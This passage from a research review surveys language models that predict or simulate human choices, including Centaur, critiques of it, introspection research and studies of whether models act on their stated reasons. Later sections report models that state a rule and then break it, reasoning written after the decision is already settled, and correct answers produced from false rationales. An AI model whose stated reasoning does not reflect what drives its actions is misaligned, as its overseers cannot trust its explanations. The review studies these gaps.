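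The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They kept its parameters fixed and trained small added modules amounting to 0.15% of its size. The training was behaviour cloning with the usual logarithmic loss, computed only on the human responses. In the slot-machine record, the loss measures how well the model predicts C, B and B, but not how well it predicts the instructions or the points.

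For each experiment, the team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with plain Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models, most of them designed for one type of task. Centaur's average loss per response was 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for the cognitive models. This means that Centaur assigned a geometric mean probability of about 64% to the choice the person actually made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

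There is therefore good evidence that Centaur transfers to new people in familiar experiments, although the comparison put the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers typically fit such a model to each participant separately and test it on held-out trials from that participant. Here each cognitive model used one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could adjust to each person using the earlier choices in its prompt.

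### A new story, a third option and a new field

Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the average loss, so lower is better.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story: magic carpets in place of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Structure: three options in place of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Field: logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

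In the first test, people repeatedly choose a vehicle, see where it takes them and choose again in search of a reward. Psych-101 includes a version of this game with spaceships and planets. The test replaces the spaceships with carpets, which changes the wording but leaves the decision problem almost the same, and Centaur performed well.

The second test, Maggie's farm, adds a third option to a two-option game from the training data. Centaur beat the cognitive model by a very wide margin, partly because the cognitive model did little better than chance. With parameters fitted to the two-option game, its loss was 0.98, compared with ln 3, or 1.10, for guessing evenly among three options. Llama is a fairer comparison, and Centaur's lead over it is also large. But Psych-101 contains games with two options and games with more than three, so a three-option game is not very far from what Centaur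 had seen.

Centaur's loss of 1.65 on the logical reasoning task may be slightly worse than guessing evenly. The questions were based on the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers. If the experiment kept all five, giving each answer equal probability would produce a loss of ln 5, or 1.61. Fine-tuning clearly improved on Llama, but it may have done so mainly by making the model's predictions less confident, without teaching it which wrong answers people find tempting.

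Centaur also predicted people's choices in six further types of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games. A year later, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) provided a broader test with Psych-201, a new collection of transcripts from 208,021 people. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's behavior better than the model it was built from did, by a modest average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10).

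### More people or more kinds of experiment

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. Model size made little difference to the loss on new participants in experiments used for training. The eight models they could compare most fairly had losses between 0.509 and 0.537, and their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur fell in the same range. On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, the same eight models had losses from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest model in each family was clearly the best.

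Training on human data also gave less of an advantage on new experiments. All fourteen trained models beat the best model without such training, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. This doesn't necessarily mean the training hurt the other eleven, because most of them were much smaller than the Qwen model. But a larger general model may simulate a new experiment better than a small one trained on millions of human choices.

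Adding participants is unlikely to change this. Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the training data while keeping all 160 experiments in it. Even on these familiar experiments, the improvement in the largest model's loss fell from 0.016 to 0.008 per doubling. They suspect that adding more kinds of experiment would help more than adding participants, but they did not vary the number of experiments.

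Kolluri and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned a model on participants' responses from past social-science experiments. According to Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, this model matched the distribution of human responses better than its base model and GPT-4o did. Because that result is about groups, it can't be compared directly with Centaur's predictions of one person's next choice. Oh and Gobet report that Kolluri's team predicted individuals' responses more accurately when they trained on pairs of answers, with one marked as preferable, than when they used ordinary fine-tuning. Neither result shows how much accuracy falls when a whole study is new. Teo argues that in strategic games, at least, fine-tuning on human responses has not closed the gap between models and people.

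### Does Centaur use the task?

Several critics suspect that Centaur makes little use of the task instructions when it predicts people's choices. People tend to repeat themselves, so someone who has pressed J nine times out of ten will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated the task description from the choice history. Centaur still outperformed cognitive models when it had no task description, and it underperformed on other tasks when it had no choice history. They conclude that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices.

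In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks in which Centaur had matched people best and changed the prompts in three ways.

- They deleted the instructions and kept the record of what happened on each trial.
- They deleted everything except the keys the person had pressed.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the prompt contained.

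Centaur beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks when given only the keys, and on all four when the instructions were deleted or replaced. It did better with the original prompts than with any of the altered ones, so it was using some of the missing information. Liu and Ding nevertheless conclude that it doesn't truly understand the instructions.

The third change is poor evidence for that conclusion. Centaur is trained to predict what a person will do, not to obey the prompt. The altered prompt showed a person who was supposedly told to press J every time but kept pressing other keys as well. Since this person was ignoring the instruction, a good predictor would keep predicting other keys. Deleting the instructions is a better test but not a decisive one, because the rest of the record often makes the task obvious. In one of the four tasks, each trial describes a tree, reports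 whether the person planted it and gives the points earned or missed. Most readers could work out the aim from a few such lines.

Oh and Gobet therefore removed the content of the trials as well. They did this with eight of their own models and not with Centaur, in 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = (ln k − L_altered) / (ln k − L_original),

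where k is the number of options and L is the average loss. Suppose there are two options, so that guessing gives a loss of 0.69. If the loss is 0.50 with the full prompt and 0.55 with part of it missing, R is 0.14/0.19, or about 0.74.

| Prompt | R |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with vague words such as "a shape" and "some points" in place of what people saw and earned | −0.12 |
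| Minimal instructions and the choices only | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions reduced predictive performance only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found, but removing the details of what people saw and earned eliminated nearly all of it. The predictions depended mainly on choice history in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had used, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

A model that only lacked information could assign equal probability to every option and score zero. These models scored below zero, so the vague prompts, which looked unlike anything in training, must also have misled them. Some of the loss that Oh and Gobet attribute to missing content may therefore come from the unfamiliar format. Training a second set of models on the vague prompts would show how much.

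Another test avoids this problem by keeping all the content but shuffling the earlier trials. Shuffling barely changed the models' predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, because the trials are independent. It did change them in a task where each offer of money depended on the person's last answer. This difference would be unlikely if the models only continued a pattern of key presses.

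The strongest version of the shortcut objection, that these models need only the choice history, therefore looks wrong, at least for Oh and Gobet's models. But none of these results shows that a model will behave differently when a rule change appears only in the instructions, which is often how a new experiment differs from an old one. Centaur's poor match with people in the 11–20 game, where it misstated some of the rules, is a reason to doubt that it will.

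### Predicting a choice and making one

Almost all of these scores come from predicting the next choice in a real person's record. A simulated participant has to make every choice itself, and the results of its earlier choices carry into its later ones.

A model can predict a person's next choice well yet fail to reproduce their behavior when it generates choices itself. If someone switches machines once in 100 trials, a rule that always repeats the previous choice correctly predicts 98 of that person's last 99 choices, but on its own it would never switch. This is the copycat problem from the theory of imitation, and Namazova and colleagues looked for it in Centaur.

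Their first task had two slot machines. One paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials the odds swapped. The data to predict came from an artificial learner, which updates its estimate V of a machine's value after each reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V).

With α at 0.5 and a starting estimate of 0.5, a win worth 1 point raises the machine's estimated value to 0.75. The learner then has about a 65% chance of picking that machine again, given the study's setting for how strictly it follows its estimates. After the swap, its estimate for the other machine gradually overtakes its estimate for this one, and it switches machines.

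Centaur predicted this learner's choices better than Llama did, but when the two models played for themselves, Llama switched machines in a more lifelike way. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end. The learner was a formula, not a person, but people and animals also switch within several trials of such a swap.

The evidence on a second task conflicts. In the horizon task, people try the less familiar machine more often when they have six free choices left than when they have one, because what they learn can still pay off. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play this game alone, it earned an average of 54.12 points, close to people's 52.78, and seemed to explore about as much as they did. Namazova and colleagues later found that Centaur failed to reproduce the difference between long and short games. Both findings could be true, because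 a player who explores a moderate amount in every game can match people's average while ignoring how many choices remain. But the task was designed to measure the effect of the remaining choices, so a researcher using Centaur to plan such an experiment would get the wrong answer.

Namazova and colleagues' last task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Centaur's training data. The player must discover a hidden rule for sorting cards, such as sorting by colour, and notice when it changes. A model designed for the task did better than Centaur both at predicting people's choices and at playing like them. Centaur kept using old rules after they had changed, and stopped using correct ones, far more often than people did.

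The theory of imitation predicts this kind of gap, but the gap doesn't always appear. In the spaceship game, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's own runs reproduced the human mix of strategies. It planned ahead in some runs and repeated previously rewarded choices in others. Researchers can't tell from a good prediction score alone whether a model has this gap.

### Prediction and explanation

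Other critics would object even if Centaur imitated people perfectly. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that predicting behaviour does not amount to explaining it, and that cognitive scientists mainly want explanations. It adds that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of a human mind and so behaves implausibly when experimenters make simple changes or give absurd instructions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises similar doubts about inferring human-like mechanisms from behaviour that matches people's.

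Binz and colleagues had offered a partial answer in the original paper by using Centaur to find an explanation. In the experiment they selected, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts who differed in reliability. The team used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to generate an explanation of how people were deciding from the experiment's records. The proposed explanation was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

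The team turned this rule into a formula, which fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 on a measure that penalizes poor fit and extra parameters (lower is better). The team then looked at the choices where Centaur did best relative to the rule. In all of these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The team replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. This formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and anyone can read it.

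The new formula was both found and tested using the same participants' choices, so it needs checking on other people. But the example shows that a model without a mechanism can still help explain behaviour. Centaur showed that the choices were more predictable than existing theories implied, and where to look for a better explanation. Oh and Gobet recommend only this use. They regard such models as estimates of how predictable people's behaviour is in a given experiment, and trust those estimates only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

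The critics are right to dispute the larger claim by Binz and colleagues that Centaur is a foundation model of human cognition. Binz and colleagues report that training on choices also made the model's internal activity a better predictor of brain scans, but a correlation with brain activity doesn't identify a mechanism either. They leave the task of turning the model into a unified theory to future research.

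### Training that makes models less like people

Training can make a model worse at something it could already do, which is called negative transfer. In the clearest case, Binz and colleagues (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions, reason or handle images. In the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, the further training nearly always made the model worse at predicting people's behavior. Fit fell by an average of 0.11 standard deviations after instruction training, 0.14 after reasoning training and 0.07 after image training.

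These effects are small but growing. For models trained to follow instructions, the gap was 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models had become better at predicting people. One possible reason is that learning to give correct answers overwrites the human errors that base models picked up from text. Nearly all the agents in the earlier sections were instruction-trained models, so some of their failures to behave like shoppers or sellers may come from the choice of model rather than the traces. Centaur's gain of 0.28 on new tasks shows that further training on human choices can make a model better at predicting people.

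Adding personal details to the prompt barely changed predictions. Binz and colleagues included each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and other details where available, and the effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. These details may have been redundant because the prompt already contained the participant's earlier choices in the experiment. Oh and Gobet note that neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 follows individuals across experiments, so researchers cannot use these datasets to test whether a person's choices in one experiment help predict their choices in another.

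Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLLM*, trained models on psychology without using human records. They used about 12,000 academic papers to describe 244 patterns, such as assertiveness and the feeling of being watched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote conversations in which several patterns interact, for instance when an assertive person gives in to a group. The training data also included general instruction-following examples and role-play dialogue from books.

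Another language model graded the results against checklists, on a scale from −100% to 100%. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, training raised the score for expressing single patterns from 18.6% to 25.7%, and the score for combining them from 54.4% to 70.3%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 41.3% and 85.1% without this training. The checklist for combined patterns came from the same descriptions of expected behaviour that were used to write the conversations. The scores therefore show that the model learned to portray people in line with those descriptions. They do not show whether it would predict a real person any better, which a test on human choices such as Psych-201 could settle.

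### From survey answers to a flight booking

Survey answers are easier to collect than decision traces, and would be a convenient substitute if an agent that matched a person's answers also made that person's decisions. Özkan (2026) tested this in *Distribution-First Population Simulation* by giving GLM-5.2 agents profiles based on 2,414 respondents to the Turkish part of the World Values Survey and having them book a flight from Istanbul to Berlin.

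| Income in the profile | Agents | Chose the cheapest flight | Chose comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Middle | 27 | 93% | 7% |
| High | 31 | 68% | 32% |

Income affected the agents' choices in the expected direction, but 80% of the agents took the cheapest flight. Özkan concludes that survey profiles carry over only weakly to decisions. The evidence is limited to one model and one task, with only two agents in the lowest group. The study also compares the agents' choices with their profiles, not with bookings by real travellers, who may well prefer cheap flights too. It therefore shows that the profiles had some influence, but not whether that influence was too weak.

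Özkan also describes how easily such a test can mislead. An earlier version checked whether agents bought a meal more often on long flights than on short ones. Flight length appeared not to affect the choices of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6 agents. But the long flight cost ten times as much and used up most of the budget, so refusing the meal was sensible. Once Özkan separated length from price, Qwen's agents bought the meal 35 percentage points more often on long flights, though GLM's bought it only 10 points more often.

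Predicting some survey answers from others worked somewhat better. Profiles built from five of a respondent's values predicted ten other attitudes about three points out of 100 better than demographic details alone did. Adding a backstory written by a language model lowered the match with survey answers by 10 to 11 points.

Votes were the hardest to predict. When Özkan's agents used their profiles to vote in a past national election, 88.0% chose the largest party, which had received 42.6% of the actual vote. Özkan blames information missing from the survey, such as voters' identities and their feelings about the candidates. Supporters of two very different parties had given nearly the same answers about their values, so the agents could not tell them apart.

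## Whether stated reasons are the real reasons, and whether models use them

When a log or survey doesn't record what determined a person's choice, researchers can ask the person. According to the theory of imitation, the answer is useful only if it names what actually caused the action, and psychologists have argued for half a century about how often people can do that. Even when they can, a model trained on their reasons may learn to repeat them without acting on them. Adding reasons helped some models and not others in the shopping experiments, but those experiments could not separate the effects of inaccurate reasons from those of models failing to act on the reasons given.

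### Explaining a choice that had another cause

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it had mattered, almost everyone said no.

Their paper also retells a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and the task was to tie them together. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later mentioned the hint. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found to be no help. All of them credited the twirling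 and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked for a reason usually apply a general theory of what tends to cause what, rather than recalling how they decided. Their answers are correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. In one test, readers of a passage from a novel said that certain descriptions had increased its emotional impact, although removing the descriptions made no detectable difference. People who had read the passage without those descriptions predicted almost exactly the effects that the other readers reported.

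Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because it measures effects on groups rather than individuals. In another test, students who had memorized the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Students gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide", which Nisbett and Wilson count as errors. But if 10% would have given the target answer anyway, the cue made no difference to about half of those who gave it, and their reasons may have been true. Nisbett and Wilson also say that they mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, but that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

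Choice-blindness experiments avoid the problem with groups by secretly swapping what one person chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) had people pick the more attractive of two faces, swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People pointed out the swap in only 13% of trials, and otherwise usually explained a choice they had not made. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, reports a similar result with shoppers who tasted jam or smelled tea. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when bitter grapefruit jam replaced cinnamon-apple.

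Many of these people may have noticed and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, repeated the experiment with 64 people while measuring their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not the person said anything, and people later identified swaps they hadn't mentioned. A wider pupil doesn't prove that someone was aware of the swap, and people who have just learned about the trick may be reconstructing the memory. Still, the results make it doubtful that people are as blind to their own choices as the earlier papers suggest.

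This correction is only partly reassuring for someone collecting rationales. If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know what they chose but will give a reason for something they didn't choose when the situation seems to call for one. Shoppers paid to fill in pop-ups are in a similar situation.

### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accept that the people in such studies gave inaccurate reasons, but blame the questions. In their model, a person can report what is in short-term memory, meaning what they are attending to at the moment. They distinguish three levels of report:

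1. The person says aloud something already in the form of words, such as a sum they are doing in their head.
2. The person puts into words something that was not verbal, such as an image.
3. The person has to select, explain or infer, for instance because someone asked for a motive.

Reports at the first two levels should leave the course of thought unchanged. A report at the third level can change it, and a person who never attended to the information can only guess. The stocking shoppers probably never thought about position, so they could not recall it when asked why they chose a pair.

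The content of a report also helps in judging whether it is accurate. Someone who says they used subgoals to solve a problem might be guessing. But if they immediately name a particular subgoal that fits both the problem and the other evidence about how they solved it, their answer is hard to explain unless they remember having that subgoal.

More recent evidence suggests that even reasons given afterwards can be accurate in some settings. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then describe how they had decided. The researchers compared these descriptions with the process that a computational model inferred from the choices. Accuracy varied a lot, but the descriptions were often highly accurate, and more so than a sample of decision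 scientists had predicted. Online shopping is more like this task than like Maier's cords, because price, size and ratings are in plain view and are plausible reasons for a choice.

The two positions conflict more over psychology than over rationales for language models. Nisbett and Wilson asked most of their questions after the choice, so their findings count mainly against interviews and pop-ups that ask why. Ericsson and Simon distrust the same questions, especially general ones about how a person usually does something. They would trust a pop-up that asks what the shopper is looking for more than one that asks why she added a product to the cart, because she probably has in mind what she is looking for. They trust thinking aloud most, but only for what the person attends to. If the earbud shopper says "Do they stay in when you run?" while opening the reviews, the remark is good evidence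 of what she wanted to know, but no evidence that the position of the link didn't matter.

Nisbett and Wilson's theory also implies that when a person explains a decision from general knowledge about why people do things, a language model with the same knowledge can synthesize much the same rationale at far lower cost. Human rationales are worth collecting when the person reports something they had in mind that an outsider could not have guessed.

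### What spoken thoughts add to the choices

Xie and colleagues tested whether spoken thoughts contain such information in a study of risky choice, using records of 72 people who thought aloud before each of 19 choices between gambles. Llama 3.1 70B wrote small programs that might describe how a person chose, and a search procedure kept improving the best one. The model saw either the person's choices alone or the choices and the spoken thoughts. The researchers scored every program on ten choices left out of the prompt.

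With the spoken thoughts, the programs fitted the left-out choices better on average, and did so for 43 of the 72 people (59.7%). The search picked the best program by its score on those same choices, so the scores overstate how well the programs fit, but this applies equally to both conditions.

The larger claim is that spoken thoughts changed the type of program for 69.4% of people. The most common change was from programs that compute a value for each gamble and subtract one from the other to programs that combine the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble before comparing. This figure is hard to interpret, because Xie and colleagues don't report how often the type changes when the search runs twice on the same data. The search involves chance, so the type might often change without any new information. The types can also be closer than they look. If A and B are the values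 of two gambles, a common rule for turning them into a probability of choosing the first is

eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ᴬ⁻ᴮ⁾).

The left side keeps the values separate and the right side subtracts them, but both give the same predictions. The better fit is therefore the stronger evidence that the spoken thoughts contained something the choices did not.

In the Game of 24, spoken thoughts reveal steps that never appear in the submitted answer. Wurgaft and colleagues turned each transcript into a graph whose nodes are the numbers a player has left and whose edges are operations. For example, a player with 3, 4, 6 and 8 who multiplies 4 by 6 moves to a node with 3, 8 and 24. The graphs show that people tried more operations on the puzzles they failed, and that only 9% of attempts contained a subgoal, usually a pair of factors of 24. The same sequences of two or three operations also recurred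 across people far more often than across runs of a program making random legal moves.

These reports are mostly the kind that Ericsson and Simon trust, since players say which numbers they are combining as they combine them. But the task suits thinking aloud unusually well, because each step is a calculation that a listener can check. Someone choosing a jacket may be able to say little more than that they like it.

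### Models that match the choice but not the thinking

Language models asked to imitate spoken thoughts tend to tidy them up. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* compares GPT-4.1, run in December 2025, with 630 remarks made by ten students while solving chemistry problems. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model's version of the next thought began, "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step", and went on to reconstruct the whole problem.

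The researchers measured how closely each remark followed from what came before. The model's remarks followed much more closely than the students', and the difference doubled from 0.22 to 0.44 (on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1) when the prompt included more detail about the problem. The model also overestimated how well the students would do. They got 36% of the steps right, while the model's average estimate was 69% with little context and 83% with more. As *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* acknowledges, the prompts were minimal and the model had not been trained on real think-alouds, so the results show a model's default behavior rather than the best it could do.

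A broader comparison suggests that the tidying removes signs of error. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) analysed 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models and 1,346 human think-alouds. When people were getting a problem wrong, their spoken reasoning became incoherent and they commented more on what they did or didn't know, whereas the models' wrong reasoning stayed coherent. An agent could learn from human hesitation which of a person's steps to distrust, but that signal may be missing if a model writes the reasons.

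*My Digital Twin Walks the City* (Izquierdo Garcia, Ureña-Pliego and colleagues, 2026) directly compares people's choices and reasons with those of personalized agents. Each of 30 people had an agent that travelled the same city routes using the same street-level pictures. At every intersection, the person and the agent each chose a direction and tagged the visual features behind the decision.

Agreement between person and agent on the route had a Cohen's kappa of 0.377. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two routes were equally popular, this value would mean that person and agent chose the same one about 69% of the time. Agreement on the reasons had a Jaccard index of 0.24. The index is the number of tags both used divided by the number either used. For example, if a person tags "trees" and "feels safe" and the agent tags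 "trees" and "wide pavement", the index is 1/3. In 49% of decisions they shared no tags, and agents gave safety less weight than people did.

Izquierdo Garcia and colleagues conclude that agents reach the right choices for the wrong reasons. The two scores can't be compared precisely, because only kappa corrects for chance, and the Jaccard index also falls when people and agents use different numbers of tags. The conclusion also treats the human tags as the real reasons, which Nisbett and Wilson would dispute. The 0.24 would be easier to judge if we knew how well a person's tags matched their own on a second walk. The agents' neglect of safety is more informative than either score because it is a consistent difference, so it can be used to predict where their routes are likely to go wrong, for instance on a pleasant street that people avoid after dark.

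### Right answers with wrong reasons

Matching people's reasons would matter little if a model didn't use them to choose its actions. When a model is trained on reasons, the loss has two parts, as in Hu and Clune's grid world. The first rewards the model for writing the recorded reason, and the second rewards it for then choosing the recorded action. But if the observation and history are enough to predict the action, the model can learn to produce both without using the reason to choose the action.

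In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025, presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this by training models on false reasons. The models answered questions about a text, and each reason in the training data stated the type of question and the facts needed to answer it. In one version of the data, both parts were correct. In the other, a program had chosen the wrong type and the wrong facts. Both versions gave the correct final answer. The table shows the models' accuracy on new questions.

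| Questions | Model | No reasons | Correct reasons | Incorrect reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping events in a life | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Overlapping events in a life | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Overlapping events in a life | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Real web searches | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Real web searches | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
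| Simple deduction | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Simple deduction | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on correct reasons worked better than training on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons and worse in the other three. Training without any reasons was best in three of the seven. So a model can reach good answers after learning to write bad reasons, and an improvement from training on reasons doesn't prove that the reasons were true.

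However, models trained on false reasons did not give them equally often in every task. On the questions about overlapping events, models trained on the wrong facts still cited the right ones in 57% to 75% of cases, which suggests that the scoring was lenient or that the training had only partly worked. On the deduction questions they never cited the right facts, so the manipulation worked best there. False reasons lowered Llama's score on those questions by 8 points but did not lower Qwen's. Bhambri and colleagues also report that, in models trained on false reasons, a correct reason did not make a correct answer significantly more likely. This is unsurprising, because the training had taught those models that correct reasons and correct answers don't go together.

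A second experiment compared reasons by how readable they were. Training on DeepSeek-R1's long, rambling reasoning gave the most accurate answers in all but one of the models, but a panel of 100 people found that reasoning the hardest to follow. The panel rated the short, correct reasons clearest, and models trained on those were the least accurate. Readers therefore can't use the clarity of a dataset's rationales to judge how much a model will gain from them.

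### From a rule to a decision to an action

An agent may fail to act on its reasons because its stated decision doesn't follow from its reasoning, or because its action differs from its stated decision. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) measured both failures in poker games among language models.

The second failure was rare. When agents had to state their decision on a separate line, the action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A program that searched Haiku's and Gemini's reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" reported contradictions in 22% to 26% of cases, but most were false alarms, because agents mention options that they go on to reject. The low rates are less impressive than they seem, since the agent wrote the action immediately after the decision and only had to repeat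 it.

To study the first failure, Wang had agents write down their chance of winning the hand, the pot odds and a rule before deciding. The pot odds are the cost of staying in divided by the size of the pot including that payment. If it costs 10 chips to stay in and the pot holds 15, the pot odds are 10/25, or 0.4. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call, which means paying to stay in without raising. In one case, Haiku put its chance at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, so the rule required a raise. Haiku restated the rule correctly but then called, citing "the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents".

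Among the errors Wang could classify, such breaches made up 33% of Haiku's and 8% of DeepSeek's. All but one of Haiku's 218 breaches were on the cautious side. Instructing Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut its breach rate from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

Wang describes these as failures to follow the agent's own reasoning, but the prompt had dictated the rule word for word. The rule is also crude for poker because it ignores position and how opponents might respond. Haiku may have given other reasons more weight than the rule, and it stated one of them. The experiment does show that a model can write a rule down correctly and still not follow it. A model could override a persona or a human rationale in the prompt in the same way. The override here was systematic, so averaging over many decisions wouldn't remove it.

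### Where training on reasons changes an agent

In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at the same question during training. They trained Qwen3 models on GPT-5.4's successful attempts at household tasks in a text world, simulated science experiments and software function calls. At several points in the training, they had each model act both with and without first writing out its reasoning.

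During training, the models improved both at acting after reasoning and at acting straight from the prompt. Acting after reasoning was better throughout, including on unfamiliar tasks, but by about the same margin. So although the models practised reasoning before every action, much of what they learned was how to choose an action straight from the prompt. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length of agents' prompts, which contain the task and the whole history and so already narrow down the next action. When choosing an action, the models placed nearly 80% of their attention on the prompt. On short exam questions in mathematics, medicine and science, the actions chosen with and without reasoning did not agree more as training went on.

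Liu and colleagues also replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another situation that supported a different action. Later versions of the model were more likely to stick with the action the prompt suggested. They see this as growing reliance on a shortcut. It could equally be a sign of competence, because a good agent should ignore reasoning that is wrong for its situation, such as advice about a tomato when it is holding a lamp.

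Their remedy is better evidence that the shortcut does harm. For a random 30% of the training examples, they dropped the second part of the loss, so the model learned to write the reasoning without direct reward for the action. In the reinforcement-learning version, this raised scores on unfamiliar tasks by 2 to 8 points in all six comparisons. For the 4-billion-parameter model, success on unfamiliar household tasks rose from 44% to 52%.

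Reasoning has more influence where the prompt doesn't make the action obvious. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. When they transplanted reasoning from another decision, the model's action tended to follow the transplanted text. They also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose an action. Early on, the probability of the action it would eventually take was 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess among four directions. By the final quarter, the probability was 0.92.

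The model's preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the text, hundreds of words before the model stated it. The first half can contribute to the decision, but the rest mostly justifies it. Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model, when asked, correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway.

### What carries over to human reasons

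In all these training experiments, programs or language models wrote the reasons. The argument from the loss function also applies to reasons written by people, because it doesn't depend on who wrote them. A shopping model trained on "Do they stay in when you run?" can learn to produce such questions and, separately, to open reviews. The effect of long prompts probably applies too, since a shopping history that includes the code of every page is far longer than a shopper's remark.

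The effects may differ in size when people write the reasons. GPT-5.4 wrote a reason for every step using only what was in the prompt, so its reasons could add little to it. People rarely give reasons, but some of the reasons they give contain facts that are not in the record, like the refund clerk's phone calls, so a model would have more to gain from using them during training.

Researchers could test whether a shopping model uses stated reasons by editing one and seeing whether the model's next action changes. If they replace "Do they stay in when you run?" with "Which is the cheapest?", a model that uses the reason should be less likely to open the reviews and more likely to sort by price.

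Bhambri's finding that false reasons often do little damage is the least safe to apply to people. A program chose those false reasons without regard to whether they sounded convincing, so there was no consistent mistake to learn. People's false reasons are plausible and tend to be the same from one person to the next. Suppose the stocking shoppers had all credited the quality of the knit, and an agent learns to imitate them. From their choices alone, it would learn to prefer the right-most pair, as they did. If it also learned to act on their stated reasons, it would compare the knit, find no difference and choose more evenly. A model that ignores reasons of this kind would therefore simulate people better.

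## Human demonstrations as training data for computer-use agents

Computer-use agents look at the screen and operate the mouse and keyboard to do jobs such as changing a setting or filling in a spreadsheet. They are meant to complete tasks, not to reproduce human behavior, but many developers still train them on recordings of people. A common test is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in real applications on an Ubuntu desktop. A script checks the final state of the computer, so an agent can pass by taking steps that no person would have taken.

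### Early recordings

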